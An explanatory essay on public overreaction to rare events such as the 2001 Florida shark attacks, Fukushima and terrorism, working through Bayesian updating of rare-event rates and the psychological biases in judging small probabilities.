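# Public overreaction to rare events, the policy swings that follow, and what this means for low-probability catastrophic risks

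## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Psychologists, economists, legal scholars and political scientists all study public overreaction to rare events. The subject covers what people and governments do after a terrorist attack, a reactor accident, a mass shooting or another dramatic but uncommon harm. Alarm spreads, news organisations cover little else for a while, and governments change the law, often quickly, and sometimes change it back a few years later. A policy swing is a large, fast change of this kind, whether or not it is later reversed. The dispute is over whether such swings make sense, given how much the event revealed about the danger.

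The critics' claim, in its strongest form, is that rare events of a given kind happen at a fairly steady rate. Nobody can know the date of the next one, but a careful person could have worked out roughly how often to expect one, so its arrival provides little new information about the future. The public and its legislators react as if it provided a great deal, and adopt measures they had no interest in a month earlier, although the danger has hardly changed. On this view, the event has not changed whether those measures are worth having.

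The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, an American, states the claim almost this bluntly in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that a government that had studied the record of terrorism beforehand would have seen small attacks every few years and large ones every decade or so, and could have extrapolated to an enormous one every, say, fifty years. It would have set its counter-terrorism budget with such an attack in mind, and kept the same budget after the attack came. Alexander chose the fifty-year figure for illustration and doesn't count attacks, so the essay explains what the claim would mean for terrorism without establishing that it is true there. He isn't asking governments to do less across the board, since he thinks they should worry more about nuclear terrorism,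 which has never happened. He also criticises people who dismiss a danger as science fiction until it first happens.

### The summer of 2001

Florida's response to shark attacks in 2001 is a stock example of overreaction. In July, a bull shark tore off a young boy's arm near Pensacola, and shark attacks came to dominate the national news. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) describe a public outcry that led to new legislation, without any reliable evidence that attacks had increased. The year's final count supports them. The University of Florida's International Shark Attack File recorded 37 attacks in Florida, compared with 38 the year before, 55 in American waters, compared with 54, and five deaths worldwide, compared with 12 (Fox News, *Shark attacks were down in 2001 believe it or not*). In early September, days after sharks killed two people on the East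 Coast over the Labor Day weekend, the state's wildlife commission voted for a ban on dives at which people feed sharks (Associated Press, *Panel proposes ban of shark-feeding divers*, 2001). It adopted the ban on 1 November.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, fairly objected in *Chumming for Chumps at Tampa Shark Conference* that 2000 was itself a record year, so "no worse than 2000" is not much comfort. But George Burgess, who directed the register, told Times Higher Education in *Eyewitness* (2001) that the rise in 2000 almost certainly came from more people spending time in the water and more reporting of incidents. If he was right, the danger to each swimmer need not have changed.

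### Putting a number on a risk

Arguing about whether a risk stayed the same requires a way to state it. The *base rate* is how often a kind of event happens in the relevant population or period. If 2,000 dams of one design stand for ten years and 20 of them fail, the base rate is about one failure a year for every 1,000 dams. A *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. If an engineer knows that one in ten dams of this design has a hidden crack, her prior that a particular dam has one is 10%.

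*Updating* means changing that probability in the light of evidence. The correct method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a test sounds an alarm for 80% of cracked dams and 20% of sound ones. An alarm is four times as likely if the dam is cracked, so it raises the engineer's probability from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 31% (odds of 4 to 9). *Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For example, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of a failure that would do $2 billion of damage is an expected loss of $2 million a year.

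### Belief and policy

People use "overreaction" for two different mistakes, either of which can happen without the other. Overreaction in belief means raising the estimated probability of an event more than the evidence justifies. Overreaction in policy means adopting measures whose drawbacks outweigh the benefit of reducing the risk.

The dam has an expected loss of $2 million a year, so engineering work that halves the chance of failure is worth $1 million a year. After a dam of the same design collapses abroad, the people living downstream decide that theirs has a one in 50 chance of failing this year, twenty times the true figure. They demand the work, and the council has it done for $400,000 a year. Despite their mistake, the work is worth much more than it costs, and the town should have done it long ago. In the next valley, everyone accepts the engineers' figure of one in 1,000, but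 the council pays $5 million a year for the same work because no councillor wants to be the one who refused. That town is $4 million a year worse off, even though nobody there misjudged the probability.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein draw a similar distinction among the ways people overreact to environmental risks. People may misperceive the risk. Experts may combine several cautious assumptions and produce an estimate far above the best guess. Or people may have an accurate estimate but ignore it because of strong emotion, an error they call probability neglect. They add that the people who demand protection are often not the people who pay for it, a reason for overreaction that has little to do with probability.

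Overdue measures that follow public alarm are also easy to find. Alexander's example is the campaign against sexual abuse that followed the allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. He says Hollywood insiders already knew that abuse was common there, so the allegations should not have changed their estimates much. But after the allegations, everyone who wanted action could count on support from everyone else who wanted it. A sensible reform can sometimes pass only after such an event, even when the event provides almost no new evidence.

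The Florida ban does not fit either mistake well. According to Associated Press' *Don't feed the sharks* (2001), the commission stressed that no evidence connected the dives to the attacks and said it only wanted to keep sharks from becoming more dangerous. Its spokesman later told the diving newsletter Undercurrent that the operators had an excellent safety record, which the agency had never questioned.

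The idea of a ban also predated that summer. Macdonald and Carter (2020), in *Blood in the Water*, trace it to a workshop in October 1999. The commissioners first voted to draft a ban in February 2000 but suspended the work that September because they lacked data. Two Florida towns passed their own restrictions early in 2001, months before the boy lost his arm. Macdonald and Carter think that fear of lawsuits over shark bites drove the commission more than any view about sharks. Neff (2014), in *The Politics of Shark Attacks*, gives more weight to the summer, saying that the governor reopened the matter and encouraged a ban when faced with a possible loss of tourists. The two accounts are reasonably compatible if the summer sped up an existing proposal. The "legislation" was a commission rule, not a statute. A House bill on shark feeding, *HB 81* (2001), was withdrawn in January 2002, according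 to the Florida Senate's entry for it.

Florida's own estimate, which Macdonald and Carter report, put the four operators' combined lost income from the ban at no more than $274,560 a year. If the state were willing to pay $10 million to prevent one death (an illustrative figure), the ban would need to prevent only one death every 36 years to justify that loss. Nobody has shown that it does, and the estimate leaves out the enjoyment that divers lost. The public's alarm in 2001 looks like a clear case of overreaction in belief, but the case against the rule depends on whether feeding changes how sharks behave towards people, and the commission acted before anyone had settled that.

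### Relief, continuing danger and reassurance

This argument does not apply to emergency relief. Alexander notes that if a hurricane strikes New Orleans, there may be no reason to revise anyone's model of hurricanes, but the city still needs aid. Relief addresses harm that has already happened, so the victims have the same claim to it however soon the next storm is expected. Higher flood walls, however, help only if another storm comes, so the case for them depends on how likely one is estimated to be.

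Alexander makes an exception for a terrorist group that has carried out one attack and is still at large with the means for a second. Spending heavily to catch that group is not an overreaction, because the risk is temporarily higher than it was.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that fear is itself a harm, and compare some visible precautions to mounted police at night, whose hoofbeats calm a neighbourhood even if squad cars catch more criminals. On that view, a measure that does nothing for safety might still be worth a modest amount of money if it reassures people. But they treat reduced fear as only one factor in the decision, and note that some precautions, such as a police officer posted at the door of a college building, may frighten people by reminding them of the threat.

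### Where the idea comes from

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people predict by resemblance and give too little weight to base rates. Their paper on availability, published the same year, proposed that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit they called the availability heuristic. A summer of news stories about shark attacks, for example, can make attacks seem more common. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein extended the idea from individuals to whole societies with the availability cascade, in which a belief spreads and reinforces itself because repetition makes it seem more plausible. Sunstein's article on probability neglect followed in 2002. He and Zeckhauser recommended cost-benefit analysis and the White House office that reviews federal regulations as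 checks on public alarm. Sunstein was appointed to run that office as they were finishing their 2009 paper.

Alexander's essay offers a rule of conduct (change your mind only a little after any single event, however big) and an explanation of why reversals happen, but no new experiments. His example comes from his own circle, the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity by evidence. After the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent backer of the movement, people told its members to speak up early about a deceptive chief executive and to insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, people told them to accuse nobody without proof and to be wary of strong boards. He says that anyone who fully adopts the lesson of each episode will keep swinging from one failure to the opposite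 one indefinitely.

A few anecdotes cannot settle whether the critics are right. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that although the precautions taken after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 look excessive now, the country may have been lucky that no larger plot existed. They rest their case on a pattern across dozens of episodes. To test it, we first need to ask how large the response to a rare event should be, given how much people can learn from one such event about the chance of another. We then need to measure the actual response in people's beliefs, their behavior and the laws that legislatures pass.

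The last questions are whether precautions fade along with the fear that produced them or last and gain new supporters, and who prepares between events for dangers that have not made the news. Florida's shark-feeding ban is still in force. In June 2026 the US House of Representatives voted to extend it to federal waters, as CBS News reported in *South Florida shark diving operators push back against Florida Safe Seas Act*. The vote followed a year in which sharks bit 11 people in the state and killed none, according to Starling's *What's Behind Florida's Push to Ban Shark Feeding?* (2026). Anglers tired of losing their catch to sharks influenced the vote as much as frightened swimmers did.

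## How far one rare event should change an estimate

Alexander's case against learning much from a dramatic event runs in four steps:

1. People already knew that events of this kind could happen, and could have estimated their rate from the record.
2. The rate is steady, and one event makes the next neither more nor less likely.
3. One more event therefore adds a single entry to a long record, and should move the estimate only a little.
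4. A small movement in the estimate seldom changes which policy is best.

Most of the dispute is about the first two steps, which Alexander assumes more than he argues for.

Alexander's easiest case is mass shootings. By any definition the United States has had more than a hundred, so anyone who wants to know which political or religious group commits most of them can count them. Adding one shooting to a list of a hundred changes no group's share by more than about one percentage point. Alexander suggests checking the list again in five years and ignoring yesterday's news until then.

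He applies similar reasoning to sexual harassment. Surveys suggest about 5% of people admit to having harassed someone, and he guesses the true figure is 10%, so a community of 10,000 would contain about 1,000 harassers. A person who already believed this would learn almost nothing from news of one harasser. By Bayes' rule, the odds between 500 harassers and 1,500 would barely change, because a report of one case is about as likely with either number.

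The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Against Recent Events* that recent events are almost never good evidence for anything, except for a few huge ones each century, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall. He says serious thinkers rely on the whole of human history instead. This is good advice about war or tyranny, where there are thousands of years of cases. But nuclear power has only been around since the 1950s, so all the evidence about reactor safety is fairly recent.

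### A pandemic from a laboratory

Alexander illustrates the method with the question of whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, using figures he says he made up. Before the pandemic, someone thinks two theories are equally likely. If leaks are common, the chance that one causes a pandemic in any given decade is 33%, and if they are rare, it is 10%. Her overall estimate is the average, about 21%.

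Suppose she learns that the pandemic did come from a leak. This was 3.3 times as likely if leaks are common, so her odds that they are common rise from even to 3.3 to 1, a probability of just over 76%. She weights the 33% by that probability and the 10% by the remainder, so her estimate for the next decade rises to about 27.5%. If the decade instead passes without such a pandemic, the evidence favours the theory that leaks are rare, but only by 90 to 67. Her probability that they are common drops from 50% to just over 42%, and her estimate for the next decade drops to about 20%.

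If she never finds out, and considers a leak and a natural origin equally likely, her estimate should be about 24%, halfway between the two estimates. Alexander adds that someone who initially thought leaks extremely unlikely should demand strong evidence before accepting that this pandemic came from one, as people rightly do with reports of UFOs. He admits that this rule is mathematically correct but dangerous and likely to go wrong.

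The estimate moves so little because the chance of a leak was not negligible under either theory. Suppose another person was 90% sure that the chance per decade was only 0.1%, and 10% sure that it was 30%. His overall estimate would be about 3%. After one leak, he should be 97% confident in the 30% theory, and his estimate should rise to 29%. Both people followed Bayes' rule, but one leak multiplied his estimate by about nine.

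### From the estimate to the decision

Alexander says that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a 27.5% chance of a lab-leak pandemic per decade should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of COVID-19 hardly matters to the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic costs $10 trillion and that a ban would remove the whole risk of a leak. The expected loss without a ban is then $2 trillion a decade at 20% and $2.75 trillion at 27.5%. A ban is right at both percentages if the research is worth $50 billion a decade, and wrong at both if it is worth $5 trillion. Learning that COVID-19 came from a lab would change the decision only for someone who values the research at between $2 trillion and $2.75 trillion a decade.

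Few people will have a threshold in such a narrow range, so the step usually holds for someone with Alexander's figures. It is much less reliable for the man whose estimate rose from 3% to 29%, because he should change his mind about a ban if he values the research at between about $300 billion and $2.9 trillion.

Many policies can also be adjusted by degree. If the estimate rises from 20% to 27.5%, the expected loss rises by three-eighths, and a laboratory that spends on safety in proportion to the danger should spend three-eighths more. That is a significant change, but a much smaller one than creating a new government department.

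### How much history the estimate rests on

Counting past events and dividing by the years works badly when the events are rare. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, gives the example of American presidents. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster relying on the record alone would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Three presidents were assassinated by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 using those 40 years would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

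A better method combines the record with a prior and tracks how much evidence the prior is worth. Statisticians often use a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a steady average rate, together with a gamma distribution, which describes a forecaster's uncertainty about that rate. The forecaster treats her prior as equivalent to having observed a certain number of events over a certain number of years. As time passes, she adds the new years and any new events to those totals. Her estimate of the annual rate is the total number of events divided by the total number of years.

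A gamma prior equivalent to *a* events in *b* years gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ). The chance of seeing *y* events in *t* years at that rate is proportional to λ^y · e^(−λt). By Bayes' rule, the updated weight is proportional to the product of the two, λ^(a+y−1) · e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, equivalent to *a* + *y* events in *b* + *t* years.

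Two forecasters may both expect one event every 100 years and still revise that estimate by very different amounts when one occurs. Suppose the first is guessing, and gives her estimate only as much weight as half an event in 50 years of records. If an event happens the next year, she has 1.5 events in 51 years, which almost triples her estimate to about 2.9 per 100 years. The second has pooled 50 years of records from 40 similar countries, which gives him 20 events in 2,000 years. The same event raises his estimate only to 21 in 2,001 years, or about 1.05 per 100 years.

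After one event, the estimate rises by a fraction of roughly one divided by the number of events the prior is worth. Alexander's imaginary forecaster raised her estimate by a little under a third, so she treated her prior as if it rested on three or four earlier pandemics from laboratory leaks. Nobody has seen that many, so unless she had enough indirect evidence to make up the difference, such as statistics on smaller laboratory accidents, she should have been less sure of her 21% estimate and more willing to revise it.

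Either forecaster would need another 99 quiet years before the estimate returned to one event per 100 years. A quiet year is weak evidence when nobody expected an event, so an estimate that rose for good reason should fall slowly.

### The Fukushima accident

In March 2011 a tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) applied the gamma rule and three other methods to the accident. They counted Fukushima as the tenth accident in which a reactor core had at least partly melted. Their prior came from a 1990 American safety study, which implied about one meltdown for every 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

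| Method | Meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, before Fukushima | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate, record only | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% |
| Steady rate with a gamma prior | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% |
| Rate that changes smoothly with time | 0.10 | 0.32 | more than tripled |
| Recent years count for more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times as high |

If the accident rate is assumed to be constant, the tenth meltdown changes the estimate about as little as Alexander would expect. But several of the accidents happened in the 1960s, and reactors have changed since then. A method that treats all reactors alike will overstate the danger before 2011 and understate how much Fukushima should change the estimate. When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque allowed the rate to fall over time, their estimate for 2010 was much lower, and Fukushima raised it far more.

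Escobar Rangel and Lévêque preferred the last method because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the accidents were independent. This method reduces the weight of past accidents by about a fifth every year, so by 2011 the previous meltdown, in 1989, counted as about 1% of an accident. Almost any new accident would have raised the estimate sharply. The resulting rate of 19.5 meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years is hard to believe as a forecast. It implies nearly one meltdown a year for the 433 reactors then running, and there were none in the following decade. Their abstract gives the increase as "a factor of ten", but their results show a factor of 44.

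Public discussion at the time had cruder errors. Two months after the Fukushima accident, an engineer and an economist wrote in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was a certainty. They had divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, and got 1.22, which they read as a probability of more than 100%. But 1.22 is the expected number of accidents, and at a steady rate it means a chance of about 70% of at least one. If they had counted Fukushima's three reactors as one accident, the chance would have been about 46%. That is still high enough to worry about, so they could have made their case without the mistake.

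### Alexander's exceptions

Alexander accepts that an attack can call for relief for the victims and pursuit of attackers who are still at large. He also lists several cases in which an event should change people's minds. It may remind someone whose model dates from 2000 to add the data since then. It may expose a deeper flaw in the model, as it would if investigators found that the Illuminati had switched last month from manipulating markets to organising terrorism. A single event can also be enough if it had seemed sufficiently unlikely. Someone who learned that King Charles was a lizardman, for example, should reconsider whether Joe Biden is one too. Finally, some events reveal a fact about a particular person rather than a frequency, as when a spouse cheats at the first opportunity.

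Alexander's critics could accept every exception on the list. Where they differ from him is in thinking that real disasters often fall under one.

### People with no estimate to begin with

Alexander's reasoning applies to people who had a considered estimate beforehand, and most people have no such estimate for most dangers. Many had never heard that laboratories experiment on dangerous viruses until the argument over the origin of COVID-19. Learning that the risk existed would naturally change their views.

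This is a reason not to call the public irrational, but it doesn't justify relying on the event alone. The forecaster who was only guessing went from 1 to 2.9 events per 100 years. If she looks up the same records as her colleague, she will have 21.5 events in 2,051 years, and her estimate will fall back to about 1.05 per 100 years. This assumes that the 40 countries are comparable to hers. Someone with no prior should react strongly only until they find the data, most of which existed before the event. This reasoning does little to excuse a government agency whose job was to have an estimate already.

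### The first event of its kind

A first case should change an estimate more than a 101st. But almost any event can be counted as the first of its kind or as one of many, depending on how narrowly one describes it. The September 11 attacks were unlike earlier hijackings, in which the hijackers usually wanted to bargain, but they also belong to a long list of attempts to kill civilians for political ends.

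How much Fukushima changes the estimate depends heavily on this choice. Counted as the tenth meltdown, it raised the simple estimate by 8%. Counting its three reactor meltdowns separately would have raised it by about 30%. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima reached the top level of the international scale for nuclear accidents, so Fukushima nearly doubled the simple estimate for accidents of that size. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque chose the broader class partly because two cases are too few for any statistical model. In the published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), they compared three definitions of an accident and found that the assumption of independence failed once they included less serious ones.

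No rule determines which reference class is right. A sensible check is to try a narrow class and a broad one, and to trust a large update only if both produce it or if there is a good reason, such as a new method of attack, to prefer the narrow one.

### When the largest events dominate

Alexander's extrapolation from small attacks to enormous ones relies on a power law, in which events become rarer at a fixed rate as they get larger. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did something close to what he recommends. They removed the 2001 attack from a dataset of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, then fitted several curves to the death tolls of the deadliest remaining attacks. Under the best-fitting power law, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare.

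They repeated the exercise on many random resamples of the data and estimated a chance of between 11% and 35% that at least one attack as deadly as that of 2001 would occur somewhere in the world over those 40 years. Stopping the record at 1998 made little difference. This is good evidence for the first half of Alexander's claim. Someone working in 2000 could have seen that an attack that large was a real possibility, even though the 2001 attack killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest.

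The evidence is weaker for the second half, that the rate was already known well enough that the attack added almost no information about it. A chance of 11% to 35% in 40 years means one such attack worldwide every 93 to 343 years. Alexander's illustrative figure was one every 50 years. Clauset and Woodard could not tell from the data whether a power law was better than two other curves, and their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied even more. Another *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) notes that they ran from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve and on how many attacks of all sizes were assumed for the decade.

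Suppose someone treats the two ends of the historical range as rival theories and, as in Alexander's example, gives each a 50% chance of being right. She begins by expecting one such attack every 146 years, and after one happens, she should expect one every 110 years. Her estimate of the rate rises by about a third, so for terrorism Alexander's conclusion holds up reasonably well even when the rate is uncertain.

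One rare event can change an estimate a lot when the record is short, as it is in economics. *The Tail that Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2015) models people who do not know how often shocks of each size hit the value of the country's capital, such as its buildings and machines. Starting in 1950, they add American data one year at a time and update what is essentially a smoothed bar chart of the shocks so far. With data up to 2007, they see almost no chance of a year in which capital loses more than a tenth of its value. Adding the data for 2008 and 2009, which cover the financial crisis, raises their estimate to about 2.5%.

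An ordinary downturn like that of 2001 hardly changes the chart, which already contains many similar years, but the crisis changes it for decades. When Kozlowski and colleagues simulated a further 30 years, beliefs about extreme shocks stayed close to where the crisis had left them, and the economy stayed depressed for almost as long even if no new crisis came. The effect weakened only modestly when they used a longer, partly invented record that went back to 1890 and included a crash in 1929 and 1930.

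A careful learner can therefore revise an estimate substantially after one event and keep the new estimate for a generation. *Scarring Body and Mind* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2020) applied the same idea to COVID-19 and estimated that fear of another extreme shock would cost the American economy many times as much as the immediate loss of output.

But their learners know only the list of past shocks, not why a crisis happened or whether anyone has fixed the cause. Kozlowski and colleagues think the financial system is probably much safer than it was before 2008, and someone who took the fixes into account would calm down sooner. The result also depends on the learners estimating how common extreme shocks are from the data alone. If they assume a bell curve instead, the crisis has a smaller and more temporary effect.

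### When one attack leads to another

The second step of Alexander's argument, that one event does not affect the next, is often false for deliberate acts. Killers imitate other killers, and a successful attack may help an organisation recruit and raise money. White points out that "self-exciting" models, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further ones, describe terrorist activity well. Researchers have fitted them to aircraft hijackings, insurgent violence in Iraq, and terrorism in South-East Asia and Colombia. This is consistent with Clauset and Woodard, who assumed only that one attack's death toll does not affect another's.

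Suppose that attacks begin independently about once a year, and that each one inspires an average of 0.3 more within a month. The expected number of attacks is then 0.08 in an ordinary month and 0.38 in the month after an attack, more than four times as many. After a few quiet months, it returns to 0.08. Imitation is therefore a good argument for a large but usually temporary update, which supports extra guards for some weeks rather than a permanent change in the law.

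An event can also make the next one less likely. After 2001, airline passengers had good reason to fight hijackers instead of cooperating with them, so the same plan would have been harder to repeat. Governments also spent heavily to prevent attacks. These changes make it hard to interpret Alexander's remark that terrorist attacks continued at about the same rate after 2001 as before. The danger may not have changed, or it may have risen while the new measures kept the rate of attacks steady.

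### What an investigation finds

An event's death toll is a poor guide to how much we can learn from it. In the early 1980s, some risk analysts wanted to measure the social cost of an accident by raising the number of deaths to a power, usually greater than one, so that one large accident would count for more than many small ones. With a power of 1.5, an accident that killed 100 people would count as 1,000 deaths, while 100 accidents that killed one person each would together count as 100. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no formula based on deaths alone was adequate, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble.

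An accident can teach engineers more about risk than a deadlier one does. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania released very little radioactive material, but a commercial reactor partly melted, and the lessons helped American regulators improve their methods for estimating the risk at other plants. A bus crash can kill more people without teaching engineers anything new about buses.

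Fukushima also provided information that a count of accidents leaves out. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, evidence emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, that waves of more than ten metres had struck the area, and both the operator and the Japanese regulator ignored it. They thought other plants were probably also in hazardous places under equally weak regulators. Anyone who had trusted the official safety figures now had a reason to doubt the process that produced them.

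Doubt of this kind can let one accident change an estimate greatly. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, compared the two main ways of estimating the risk for a world with 400 reactors. Past accidents suggest a major accident every 25 years, while engineers' models of how a plant might fail suggest one every 2,500 years. Suppose someone gave the engineers' estimate a 95% chance of being right and the estimate from past accidents a 5% chance. She would expect an accident about once in 420 years. If one happened the next year, the odds would shift by a factor of about 100 in favor of the estimate from past accidents. She should then give that estimate an 84% chance of being right and expect an accident about once in 30 years.

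Her estimate is now 14 times as high, compared with an 8% increase from the steady-rate methods, and she has made no mistake. A fair objection is that she should not have been 95% confident in the engineers by 2011, because she should have made most of this update after Chernobyl, 25 years earlier.

An investigation can also lower the estimate of risk. If the cause was a fault in one machine or a hazard confined to one site, fixing it may leave the risk lower than anyone thought before the accident. It is often unclear how far to change the estimate until investigators report, which favours interim precautions that are easy to reverse.

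### A test for a large update

Four questions cover most cases:

1. How many comparable events were already on record? If there were dozens, one more should change the estimate by a few per cent. If there were none or one, it may double or triple.
2. Did the event happen in a way that the earlier estimate had left out? If so, the estimate was wrong for every place with the same weakness, and the number of past events matters much less.
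3. Does this event make another more likely for a while, because the attackers are free, others may copy them, or the same faulty part is in use elsewhere? If so, the estimate should rise sharply and then come down again.
4. Would the new estimate change the decision? If the same measure was worth having at the old estimate, the event is not the reason to adopt it.

The Florida shark attacks of 2001 gave no reason to change the estimate on any of the first three questions. The state had 38 attacks the year before, nobody discovered a new cause, and one bite does not lead to another. Fukushima gave little reason on the first question if one counts every meltdown, but good reason on the second, at least for plants on coasts where nobody had taken old records of tsunamis seriously. The accident was much weaker evidence for a reactor far from the sea with an independent regulator.

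## Why people misjudge or ignore small probabilities

Hardly anyone applies Bayes' rule when they hear of a disaster. Psychologists have found several ways in which untrained judgement departs from it, and writers on public overreaction tend to conflate four of them. The example of a traveller who cancels a flight a week after a bomb destroys an airliner can show how the four differ.

| Error | What goes wrong | Why he cancels |
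|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | He judges a particular case by what it resembles, and gives too little weight to how common such cases are | A nervous man at the gate looks like a bomber, so he probably is one |
| Availability heuristic | He judges how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind | He can picture last week's bombing, so bombings must be common |
| Overweighting of small stated probabilities | He knows the figure but acts as if it were larger | The risk is one in ten million, but he treats it like one in 100,000 |
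| Probability neglect | He reacts to how bad the outcome would be, with little regard to how likely it is | Being blown up is too horrible to risk at any odds |

Of these mistakes, only the availability heuristic would give a traveler the wrong idea of how often bombs destroy airliners. Learning the true figure should change his mind if that is why he wants to cancel his flight, but if he is making one of the other mistakes, he may already know the figure and cancel anyway.

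### Judging a case by what it resembles

Kahneman and Tversky reported the classic experiment on base-rate neglect in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative 45-year-old who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

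Bayes' rule lets us check whether the two groups' answers are consistent, even though nobody knows how many times more likely Jack's description is for an engineer than for a lawyer. Suppose people in the first group think Jack is equally likely to be either. They started from odds of 3 to 7 that he was an engineer, so they must think the description is 7/3 times as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer. People in the second group started from odds of 7 to 3. If they read the description the same way, their odds should be 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Averaged over the five descriptions, the first group answered 50% and the second 55%.

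So people did use the proportions, but very little. They knew how to use them, because when they were asked about a man with no description, the two groups gave the correct answers of 30% and 70%. Kahneman and Tversky also invented a man named Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked. His description deliberately gave no clue to his job, so the answers should still have been 30% and 70%, but both groups said 50%.

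Base-rate neglect misleads people most when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose that one bag in a million contains a bomb, and that a sniffer dog barks at 99% of bombs and at 1% of harmless bags. After a bark, the chance that the bag contains a bomb is only about one in 10,000. Someone who forgets how rare bombs are will think the bag is almost certainly dangerous. Base-rate neglect therefore predicts that after an attack people will suspect far too many bags, parcels and strangers that resemble the ones in the news. It does not directly predict how frequent people will think attacks are, because it concerns how they judge particular cases.

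For that reason, "base-rate neglect" is often the wrong name for a strong reaction to a disaster. Jack's description gave no information about how many engineers were in the group, but a disaster is evidence of how often disasters happen, because it adds an entry to the record from which people estimate the base rate. Someone who raises her estimate after a disaster is using the base rate, though she errs if she lets one vivid case outweigh the rest of the record. The forecaster with 20 events in 2,000 years of pooled records should barely change his estimate after another one. If he starts expecting one every ten years, he is in effect ignoring those records.

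### Ease of recall

The availability heuristic works well enough most of the time, because common things are usually easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people listened to a list of 19 famous names and 20 less famous ones. In some lists the famous names belonged to women, and in others to men. Most listeners wrongly thought the sex with the famous names had more names on the list.

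The listeners in that experiment were not frightened, and they had heard every name only minutes before. Unlike the famous names, a disaster in the news is recent and many people have seen pictures of it, which makes it easier to recall. If people rely on this heuristic, their estimates should jump after an event and drift down as the memory fades, whether or not the record has changed.

A film can make a disaster seem more likely without adding anything to the record of real events. *The China Syndrome*, in which the heroes narrowly prevent a reactor accident, came out in the same month as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the film made a catastrophic accident seem more likely by making it easier for the public to imagine.

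They also describe the opposite error, which they call unavailability bias. When people can't recall any examples of a danger, they give it too little weight. People then treat a danger that has never happened, or has not happened for 60 years, in much the same way as one that cannot happen.

### When someone states the odds

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles when they know the odds. It multiplies each outcome's value to the person by a "decision weight" instead of by the outcome's probability, which an expected-loss calculation would use. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) explains that researchers infer these weights from people's choices rather than asking people for them. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

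One of the original problems offered people $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble is worth $3,200 on average, but only 20% of people took it. They gave too much weight to the one-in-five chance of getting nothing. But most people preferred an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to losing $3,000 for certain. Researchers later put the original questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17 questions (IPS News, 2020, *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test*).

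People care most about reducing a risk to zero. When asked to imagine being forced to play Russian roulette, most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, though either lowers the chance of death by one in six. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that the horror of the example explains some of the difference.

A 1992 version of the theory has a formula for the weights. A probability *p* gets the weight

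p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is about 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. At 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, and a chance of one in 1,000 gets about 0.8%. When *p* is very small, the formula is close to *p* to the power of 0.69, so a risk that is ten times smaller gets a weight only about five times smaller.

Prospect theory predicts that people who know the odds of a rare event will overpay for protection against it, and by a larger factor the smaller the risk. But Kahneman and Tversky doubted that their probability-weighting curve was reliable for extremely unlikely events, which they thought people either exaggerate or ignore.

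### When only the outcome matters

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotion makes people even less responsive to probability than prospect theory allows. He claims that the difference between a likely terrible outcome and an unlikely one matters far less to them than it should, not that they ignore it entirely.

Sunstein distinguishes probability neglect from the availability heuristic. People who rely on availability try to estimate how likely an event is but get it wrong, while people who neglect probability do not consider the likelihood. He admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

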